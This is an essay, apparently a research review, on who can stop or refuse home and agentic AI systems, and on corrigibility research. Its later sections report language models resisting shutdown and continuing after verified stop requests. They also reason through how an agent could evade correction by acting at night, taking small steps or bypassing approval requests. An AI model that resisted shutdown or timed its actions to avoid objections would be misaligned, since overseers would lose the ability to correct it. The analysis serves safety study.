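This imbalance also exists within families and shared houses. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and then held one-hour interviews. They call the person who sets up a home's devices and adds new functions the *pilot* and the others *passengers*. This split was common in homes with several users, and it affected the habits people formed around the devices. The homes reflected the pilot's values, which made it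 harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

For example, a pilot who works in an office and wants to save energy might set the heating to 17 degrees on weekdays. A passenger who is at home all day can turn up the dial every morning, but can't change the schedule without the app. If the thermostat learns only from the pilot's settings, the passenger will have to keep turning up the dial.

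Workers in other people's homes are less able to object. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK. All of them regularly encountered AI-driven devices, such as cameras that classify what they record, both at work and in their own homes. Their employers decided how the devices at work operated. The agencies that placed them often made it harder to object, through vague contracts, little training and a tendency to side with employers in disputes.

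The same people had more control at home, where they or their families owned the devices. But gender still influenced who administered the devices, and participants were unsure what data the devices kept. Leaving a job may not end the problem, because a system's profile of a worker can remain in the employer's home. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but they show that a person can have much less power to refuse in an employer's home than in their own.

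Sometimes the person with the most control over a home's systems is a danger to others who live there. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) cites research on abusive relationships in which one partner used the heating, hot water and lighting to exert power over the other. A design that always lets the account holder override everyone else would help an abuser who holds the account. A dial that anyone can turn gives the other partner some relief, as long as the account holder can't lock it from a phone.

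### Refusing an agent before it runs

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of standing refusals for AI agents, based on privacy laws, earlier studies of opt-outs, and the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies.

The proposal separates two kinds of consent that software companies often combine. The *integration preference* concerns whether a company may add an agent to somebody's software. The *activation preference* concerns whether the agent may run in the background. If an update adds an agent to a mail program, for example, the owner might be happy to have it summarise a long message on request but not want it to read new mail all night. Under the proposal, agreeing to integration doesn't imply agreeing to activation, and the agent may not run in the background unless the owner has actively chosen to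 allow it.

These two preferences don't cover people who install an agent themselves, as OpenClaw's users do. Those people could use a second group of preferences, which limits what an agent may do after it finishes a task. The strictest requires the agent to leave, and removes its access and scheduled jobs. The next lets it stay available but stops it from starting anything unasked, including reminders and suggestions. The loosest lets it act unprompted within its original job but stops it from moving into new apps or taking on new roles. Each stricter limit includes the looser ones.

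Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to test whether software could apply such preferences. In one, a user signs up for a productivity assistant with access to files and web search. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour in the background. Without a check, the assistant can use both immediately, as if the original consent covered them. The prototype compares each tool with a record of what the user agreed to, and keeps new kinds of tool turned off until the user approves them.

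Another prototype books a weekend trip. Under the platform's default settings, four of its six actions go ahead without the user's approval. With the user's preferences in place, the agent has to ask before doing anything the user hasn't explicitly allowed, and if nobody answers, it doesn't take the action.

#### How the refusal reaches other systems

An agent often passes work to other agents and tools, so it has to pass on any refusal with the work. Web browsers already do something similar with Global Privacy Control, a signal that a person does not want websites to sell or share their data. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends.

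Agents have no equivalent yet. Neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, has a field for privacy preferences. Kochar and colleagues put the signal in a general-purpose field called "meta", so that every system receiving the data also received the preference. A refusal of background activity could be sent the same way if developers agreed on how to write it.

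A signal is only a request, though. When a prototype agent researched a phone across eight publishers' websites, the publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging its visits, but the company providing the language model kept almost the same log as before.

Software that blocks actions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the recipient's goodwill. In the productivity prototype, a check runs before every tool call, so the assistant can't use an unapproved tool. This works only where somebody has installed the check, and only for actions that pass through it.

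The other way to make companies comply is by law. Two earlier web standards, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, let people state their wishes, but Kochar and colleagues attribute their failure to their lack of legal force. Global Privacy Control has done better. California's privacy law gives people the right to use it to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data, and every browser there must include it from 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions, and compliance is improving slowly.

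But those rules cover what companies do with data, and an agent can run in the background without selling any. Kochar and colleagues say the United States has no legal framework for AI agents and that extending the existing privacy controls won't be enough. For now, people who want to refuse background activity must rely mainly on software that blocks it or on the company's cooperation.

It is also hard to check whether an agent has complied. Owners can inspect the machine if the agent runs on their own computer, but if it runs in a company's data centre and completes a purchase overnight, they have to trust the company's account of what it did and which data it deleted.

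The prototypes show that programmers can build these controls, but not that people would understand or use them. Kochar and colleagues did no user study, and they warn that too many choices could repeat the experience of cookie banners. Existing settings are already confusing. Only 40% of the settings in their audit were documented as being on or off by default.

These preferences also apply only to the user's own agent. Someone can refuse to let their agent read mail in the background, but a friend's agent can still read every message they send to that friend.

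### A stop button in European law

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category based on what a system is for. The people overseeing these systems must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The EU AI Act limits who may use an AI system's stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to supply a system that people can interrupt, and the organisation using it has to assign people to oversee it. That organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks. Public authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but they have no power over the button. Article 14 doesn't give the button to the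 people the system affects either, so job applicants can't stop an employer's AI system that is wrongly rejecting them, although the employer's overseer can.

This part of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This part will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament had approved the delay by 423 votes to 57 to allow time for the necessary technical standards, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

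Most ambient systems in a home will fall outside Article 14 even then. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, and medical devices and machinery among the products. Neither a motion-sensing lamp nor an agent that sorts one person's email is on that list. The same agent would probably count as high-risk if a company used it to sort job applications.

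Thermostats and blinds usually fall outside the high-risk rules for a different reason. The amendment narrows the definition of a "safety component", so a product doesn't automatically face high-risk duties if its AI only assists users or optimises performance and a failure would pose no risk to health or safety. Software that learns when to lower the heating mostly optimises performance, while software that a manufacturer relied on to keep a gas burner from overheating would be much more likely to count as a safety component. Cases in between are difficult because an energy-saving function can become a health risk when somebody in the house is ill or the pipes are about to freeze.

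Household robots may come under other rules. The European Parliament says AI in machinery will have to comply only with machinery safety law, which must ensure an equivalent level of protection.

In Europe, the AI system behind a programme like Xcel's might count as critical infrastructure if it helped run the electricity supply, and it would then need a stop control. But the utility would choose who could use that control, so a household with a locked thermostat could still be left as hot as the ones in Colorado.

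### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using the same instructions, which Perez had fixed in advance. For each incident, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements under a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

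Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, about 80%. This count uses a strict definition of stopping, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one in which nothing stopped the system.

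Built-in automatic cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the other 209.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, a stop was available but went unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Perez asked whether people in these cases lacked the legal authority or the technology to stop the system.

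| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

For most harms, somebody could have stopped the system, but nobody had clear authority to make them do it. For physical harm and agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the technology to stop the system was usually missing. This suggests that a legal right to stop an agent would achieve little unless somebody also built a way to do it.

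However, the evidence for background software is limited. Of the 30 agentic systems without the necessary technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. Perez's definition also excludes controls that only react to a momentary condition, such as automatic braking, so a thermostat responding to a motion sensor probably wouldn't count as agentic. Of the 51 cases in the physical row, 18 involved chatbots, mostly about self-harm or medical advice.

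The "possible" category is also broad enough to include stops that would have required technology nobody had yet developed, as in a fatal 2016 crash when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. None of the 1,213 incidents received the label "not feasible even in principle".

The database collects things that went wrong, so the 80% figure isn't a failure rate for AI systems in general. People are also less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented. The database contains many public harms, such as deepfakes, but few of the small domestic mistakes that an ambient system might make.

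Using language models to code the incidents adds uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models gave the same answer for about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, and for about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because "no stop" was so often the right answer. The models can also make the same mistake: Perez reviewed 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

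The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain still. Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it, and the total depends heavily on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. The overall share without a stop is more certain, since resolving the disputed cases the other way would only raise it from 80% to about 86%.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

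Perez then searched 40 AI laws, standards and company policies for requirements about stopping AI systems. Only seven contained binding ones: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Most of these allow somebody to suspend a service or a customer's right to use it. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law address systems already running.

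The Korean and Vietnamese laws give public officials a more direct role than the European law does. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnamese agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organisation supports its use.

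The figure of seven out of 40 depends on what Perez counted. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting these as one entry would make the figure seven out of 28. They also include voluntary standards and corporate policies, which couldn't impose a legal duty on anyone else. Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which allow officials to take an unsafe automated vehicle off the road. But even the seven binding laws leave large gaps, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may start again.

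### A stop that anyone can use

If too few people can stop a system, one answer is to let everyone stop it. Escalators, for example, have a red button within reach that anyone can press without permission or expertise.

Giving people a stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later.

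The opposite risk is that somebody presses the button without good reason. An escalator that stops suddenly can injure the people on it, and people have more reasons to misuse the stop controls on other systems. A burglar would like to stop a security alarm, and an abusive partner might stop the heating. If an email agent obeyed a stop command from anyone, a spammer could shut it down with one message.

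A stop can also be too broad even when the person using it has the right to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez notes that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. Anyone whose background agent relied on either model would have lost the agent too, even if it was working well.

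Designers can reduce misuse by letting more people make temporary, local changes and fewer people make lasting ones. A guest might be able to raise the heating for an hour, while only a resident can change the schedule. A visitor might be able to halt a robot but not delete its settings.

Restarting needs a separate rule. Suppose a visitor stops a robot vacuum cleaner because it has caught a child's hair, and the owner, who is at work, sees only that the cleaning has stopped. If the owner can restart it from a phone, they can override the visitor's stop without knowing about the child. Requiring somebody to press a button on the robot before it can restart leaves that decision to a person who can see the child.

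## What this means for corrigibility

A restart button on a robot vacuum cleaner protects the child only if the robot doesn't interfere with the button. Today's vacuum cleaners don't, because their software can't plan ways to stop someone from using it. A more capable system could have a reason to interfere, since it can't finish a job while it is off. Corrigibility researchers study when a system has such a reason and how designers might remove it. In most of their models, somebody is there to press the button, which is often untrue of ambient systems.

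### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model. A robot is considering an action, such as sending an email, that has value U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot aims to maximize value for the human.

The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

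A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over everything the robot considers possible,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U].

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better than both if the robot is unsure whether the action will turn out good or bad. The human's answer gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot does better with a working off switch than without one.

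In an invented example, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. On average, acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5, and waiting is worth 9 because the human blocks the bad case.

The result depends on many assumptions. The robot must be unsure about U, aim at the human's benefit and treat the human's decision as evidence. Waiting must not reduce the payoff, the game must last only one round, and the human must be the robot's only source of further information. Above all, the human must be present, understand the proposal and answer it.

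Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption that the human chooses well. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

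Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting helps when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answers depend closely on U. If the human presses the switch at random, the first term disappears and waiting can't help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

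Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the same researchers found that an underconfident robot is ineffective, since it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing.

### When the owner may not answer

Someone who is asleep would judge the email better than a toddler would, but the system may never receive their answer. Let *q* be the probability that an objection to a bad action arrives in time (the chance of a catch in the earlier model of veto windows), and let *c* be the value lost by waiting. Suppose for now that people never object to good actions.

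If silence means consent, waiting prevents a share *q* of the harm, so it beats acting at once by

*q* · E[max(−U, 0)] − *c*.

In the invented example, the advantage of waiting is 4*q* − *c*. If the owner always answers (*q* = 1), waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay, *c*, is less than 4. If *q* = 0.2, the advantage is 0.8 − *c*, so even a small delay can make waiting not worthwhile.

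If the system treats silence as refusal, it also skips good actions that nobody approves. Suppose the owner answers a fraction *q* of all proposals, whether good or bad. Waiting is then worth 9*q* − *c*, where *c* is the loss from waiting, which the table leaves out. At *q* = 0.2, waiting is worth 1.8 − *c*, compared with 5 for acting at once.

| Chance of a timely answer | Act at once | Wait, silence means consent | Wait, silence means refusal |
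|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5.04 | 0.09 |

An agent therefore has less incentive to respect a weak channel, especially one that relies on approval requests. If a system always obeys, an approval request is more cautious than a veto window. But a system that weighs up whether to obey loses the whole value of the action when an approval request goes unanswered, and only the time spent waiting when a veto window does. In this example, the agent does better by bypassing an approval request whenever the owner answers less than about 56% of the time. An owner who is often away shouldn't rely on the agent's own reasons for waiting, and would be safer with a mail account that blocks anything they haven't approved.

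Mistaken objections make waiting even less attractive. If the owner accidentally cancels one good email in ten, the average loss is 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 gained by waiting at *q* = 0.2.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines other assumptions of the game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader framework, a machine learns what a human wants by interacting with them. When asking takes the human time and effort, the best robot sometimes acts without asking, though it still stops if someone tells it to. The essay treats this as a borderline case and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a robot that asked permission before touching each couch cushion would be fully corrigible but practically useless.

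The essay also extends the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and the human rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot can do better by staying on and proposing something else, so it has a reason to ignore the command. This reason disappears if the human has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. Likewise, if the owner of a thermostat or an email agent can object to one action only by stopping the whole system, a stop command is poor evidence that the owner wants the system off.

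An agent can have more to lose by waiting when other agents are involved. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that are corrigible individually remain so in a group. If two households' agents both try to book the last table at a restaurant, each may lose it by pausing to ask. Each would then have a reason to book before asking, even if it would have waited had it been the only agent.

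### When the system knows more than its owner

An owner who answers every message may still know too little to judge the proposal. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a robot can then have a reason to act without asking, even if it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The owner's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the owner knows. The code is either legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, which only the agent knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

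| Owner's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, an owner with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code there is worth −1 on average. An owner with version 2.0 should approve. This policy averages 1 over all four cases. The agent and owner do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, which averages 1.75. The agent doesn't ask about legacy code because an owner with version 1.0, not knowing which code it was, would refuse a useful action.

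The agent could fix the problem in this case by stating in its request which code it had. The owner could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent would lose nothing by asking every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to the human.

Garber and colleagues also found that partial improvements don't always help. In some cases, giving the human more information or allowing a limited message makes the agent defer less often under the best strategy. An email agent could probably attach the full text of a draft to its request, but an agent that has read 3,000 messages can't fit them all into a notification. The owner would have to decide from a summary written by the agent, which would choose what to include.

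### Choosing the moment and the size of the step

The system in these games can't change the chance that a person will answer, but an ambient system that decides when to act can, because people are more likely to answer at some times of day than at others.

Suppose *q* is 0.6 at 7 p.m., when the owner is on the sofa with a phone, and 0.01 at 3 a.m. A robot with the goals assumed in the off-switch game would choose to act in the evening, because it wants the owner's judgement. With a veto window, the action is worth 7.4 on average at 7 p.m. and 5.04 at 3 a.m., so at 3 a.m. the robot should wait until evening unless the delay would reduce the action's value by more than 2.36.

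A system that developers score on completed actions has the opposite incentive, to act when the owner is less likely to cancel. The owner in the example would object to one action in ten, but objections cancel 6% of all actions at 7 p.m. and 0.1% at 3 a.m. Training that rewards completed actions will favour acting at night. A developer who compares the two schedules and keeps the one with fewer cancellations will also choose the night, even though the owner gets less value from it.

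An agent with no user interface can escape correction without resisting anyone, by acting when few objections can reach it. It can do this even while announcing each action, honouring every objection it receives and never interfering with its off switch.

A system can get a similar result by taking smaller steps, because people are slower to respond to small changes. Suppose a thermostat lowers the heating by four degrees at once, and the chance that somebody objects is 60%. If it takes eight steps of half a degree, with a 5% chance of an objection to each, the chance of any objection falls to about 34%. Someone who vetoes only the sixth step has already accepted a drop of two and a half degrees. The risk is greater for an agent that deletes files or spends money, because people eventually feel the cold but may not notice a missing file or a small payment.

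Very large steps can also escape correction, because a person who approves a whole plan may not foresee what it involves. The comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* point out that somebody has to decide what counts as one action. A single proposal could be to make paperclips, to build a paperclip factory or to bend one piece of wire. One commenter argues that people can't always judge small actions safely either. If an AI asked a person to approve each bit before sending it over the internet, the person could read every bit without understanding what the message would do.

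Limits on timing and step size therefore have to come from outside the system. An owner could allow emails only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. and have the thermostat count all of a day's changes as a single step. These rules can also block useful work, since people run background agents partly to get things done overnight, and a frost can require a response before morning.

### Avoiding correction without meaning to

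An owner can't tell from the timing alone why an agent acts at 3 a.m. A developer may have scheduled it at night because computing is cheaper then, or training may have rewarded actions that nobody cancelled. A capable agent might also have worked out that its owner would object and waited until the owner was asleep. The owner is equally unprotected in each case, but the remedies differ. Changing the schedule is enough if a developer chose the time, but a system that has learned to prefer unobserved moments may find another, such as the owner's weekly swim.

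*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives an example of a robot that learns to avoid interruption without any model of people. The robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut down the robot if it is outside and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. This reduces the average reward for going outside to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The interruptions have led it to avoid the place where they happen, even though it hasn't resisted the person or disabled anything.

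"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the warehouse. The paper calls a learner *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. The learner then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the total future reward, Q, of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets, where γ reduces the weight of later rewards:

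Q-learning: reward + γ · (highest Q available in the next situation)

Sarsa: reward + γ · (Q of the action the robot takes next)

When a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate of the value of going outside, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, which is still to carry a box, so the forced stop doesn't count against going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires that the robot keep trying every action and that people not interrupt it with certainty from the start, because then it would never learn what happens outside. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several learners at once.

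This remedy has a drawback for systems that are supposed to learn from corrections. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the right rewards, so the system has nothing to learn from an interruption. If someone turns up a thermostat because the schedule is wrong, a learner of this kind obeys for the moment but still treats 17 degrees as correct. A household needs a thermostat that uses the override to revise its estimate of what people want, but not to find times when they won't object. The off-switch game addresses the first requirement, and safe interruptibility addresses the second.

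*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether a learning agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. The agent moves across a grid to a goal and can take a shortcut over a marked square. It loses 30 points for crossing the square if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs, and nothing otherwise. The designers want it to take the long way round every time, but it gets more reward for doing so only under supervision. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on this and three other tasks in which the reward omits part of what the designers want. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but did badly by the designers' standard.

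Leike and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for behaving differently when its supervisor is absent, or inspecting it at random. An owner could inspect at random by having an agent hold a random tenth of its overnight emails until morning. If the owner rejects 10% of the held emails but cancelled only 0.1% of the others, the veto window isn't working at night. This wouldn't show whether the agent was deliberately waiting until night to send emails the owner would reject, but the owner would know to change the schedule.

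A system can also become harder to correct even when people's objections reach it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes *structural incorrigibility*, in which an agent that modifies itself loses the ability to learn from correction, without any hostile intent. A person's objection then changes nothing beyond the case at hand. A test of whether the agent obeys commands could miss this, because the agent might still obey each one.

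### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask that a system do more than accept correction. It also shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it should keep itself correctable as it changes and builds new systems. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. For a headless agent, that could mean noticing that its alerts are going to an old phone number and finding another way to reach the owner.

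The shutdown button is a small version of this problem. An agent gets one score for doing its work when nobody presses the button and another for shutting down when somebody does. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent does better by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the agent does better by causing one, perhaps by behaving so badly that people switch it off.

An obvious remedy is to make the two outcomes equally good. Let U_N be the score for normal work and U_S the score for shutting down. The designer adds an adjustment to U_S,

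f = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses],

recalculated for each action the agent considers. The agent then expects the same score either way and won't pay anything to change the chance of a press.

One of the two faults Soares and colleagues found in this approach is that the agent won't give up anything to ensure that its helper programs can be shut down. For example, if it writes software to run the machines on a building site, it will leave out the shutdown command if including it takes slightly longer. An email agent with the same fault could leave background jobs running after its owner has stopped the main program.

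The other fault is that the agent can raise its adjusted score without making a good outcome more likely. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The adjusted score is what the agent expects to score if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, although it doesn't affect the coin.

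*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that if an agent can alter its own rewards as well as shut down, no single reward function that it simply maximises can guarantee all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for a shutdown button. Hudson offers a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of these criteria, with an extension for the fifth, which concerns new agents that the system creates.

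Thornley (2024) shows in *The shutdown problem* that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise a score. Thornley proves three theorems under assumptions that look harmless. First, agents that prefer the shutdown button to be pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome they prefer. Second, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Third, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether somebody presses the button later. People want patience from an agent that looks after an inbox for a year, so this trade-off applies directly to ambient systems.

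In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it when left alone, but prefers to obey when its owner says to drop it. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the outcome another reason to stop.

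This is a good reply when people make requests. It is weaker for an ambient system, because a dog with these preferences will eat whatever it finds when its owner isn't looking. Thorstad's argument concerns requests to stop an AI before it causes a catastrophe, when people may well be watching closely, but few people watch a program that files their email.

Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent wouldn't care whether it ran for two hours or five, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off early. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which small agents learned to collect coins on a grid while choosing at random how long to run. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses the longer run only part of the time, even when running longer would let it collect far more coins,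 and that the loss grows with the number of coins it leaves behind.

Indifference to being switched off gives an agent no reason to accept smaller corrections. A veto or an override usually leaves an ambient system running for just as long as it would have otherwise. If a night's run is equally long either way, the agent could still prefer sending its email to having the owner cancel it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the instruction to shut down from the choice of what work to do. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, so designers could in principle rank obeying a stop instruction above any amount of finished work. But this too helps only after somebody has given the instruction.

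*Human Control* comes closer to covering cases where the owner is absent. As Hudson summarises its criteria, a system should shut down on request, make sure that shutting down does no harm, and keep a human informed enough to request a shutdown when that would be beneficial. An agent that acts while nobody is watching can meet the first two criteria and fail the third. Hudson's method guarantees only the first, and whether a system meets the other two depends on the goal its designer started with.

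All these proposals also depend on someone programming or training the system correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that people should be able to redirect a system even if its code contains errors. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors a shutdown that needs only one small, verified module to work. Cutting the power to a boiler doesn't require even that module. If shutdown instead depends on everything the system believes about human preferences, a mistake there could make it confident that its owner's objection is wrong.

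### Systems trained to defer

A system trained to defer to people might not need an incentive to do so, just as people obey fire alarms without calculating whether they will benefit. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats a human override as a hindrance to an agent pursuing almost any goal, calls this the strongest reply to its own argument and attributes the idea to Paul Christiano. Training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable, so that a system that is nearly corrigible tends to become more so.

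Shutdown experiments give this reply mixed support. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a related test, in which a shutdown notice interrupts a model solving maths problems. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. It complied every time when the instructions also made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, even when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it.

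Google DeepMind concludes that unclear priorities explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive, and sees the risk as one of accidents. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. A commenter on the post argues that the model may still have worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and that a clear instruction merely outweighed that reason. If so, designers would need a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

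Clear instructions haven't always stopped models from interfering with shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Thorstad, one instruction to comply reduced interference to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind tried an earlier set of Palisade's clarified instructions and found them less effective than its own, so wording explains part of the disagreement.

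Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is especially a problem for headless agents, because an agent that starts on a schedule may have no message from a user and may get only a standing instruction.

The newest results are more encouraging. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and noted how seven recent models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed most often on the second set, at 11.7% overall,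 and in the developers' sessions it failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop.

Some models carried on after confirming that the request to stop was genuine. Their stated reasons included unfinished work. Kimi K3 received a warning about its token budget that included an instruction to stop, and decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In many of the failures, the agent continued with the task without explanation.

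The models obeyed much less often when they couldn't verify who had sent an instruction. On the harder set of tasks, failures to obey rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Biyani and colleagues also hid 32 fake stop requests in files and query results that each agent read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model that defers readily will also defer to strangers if it can't check who is asking.

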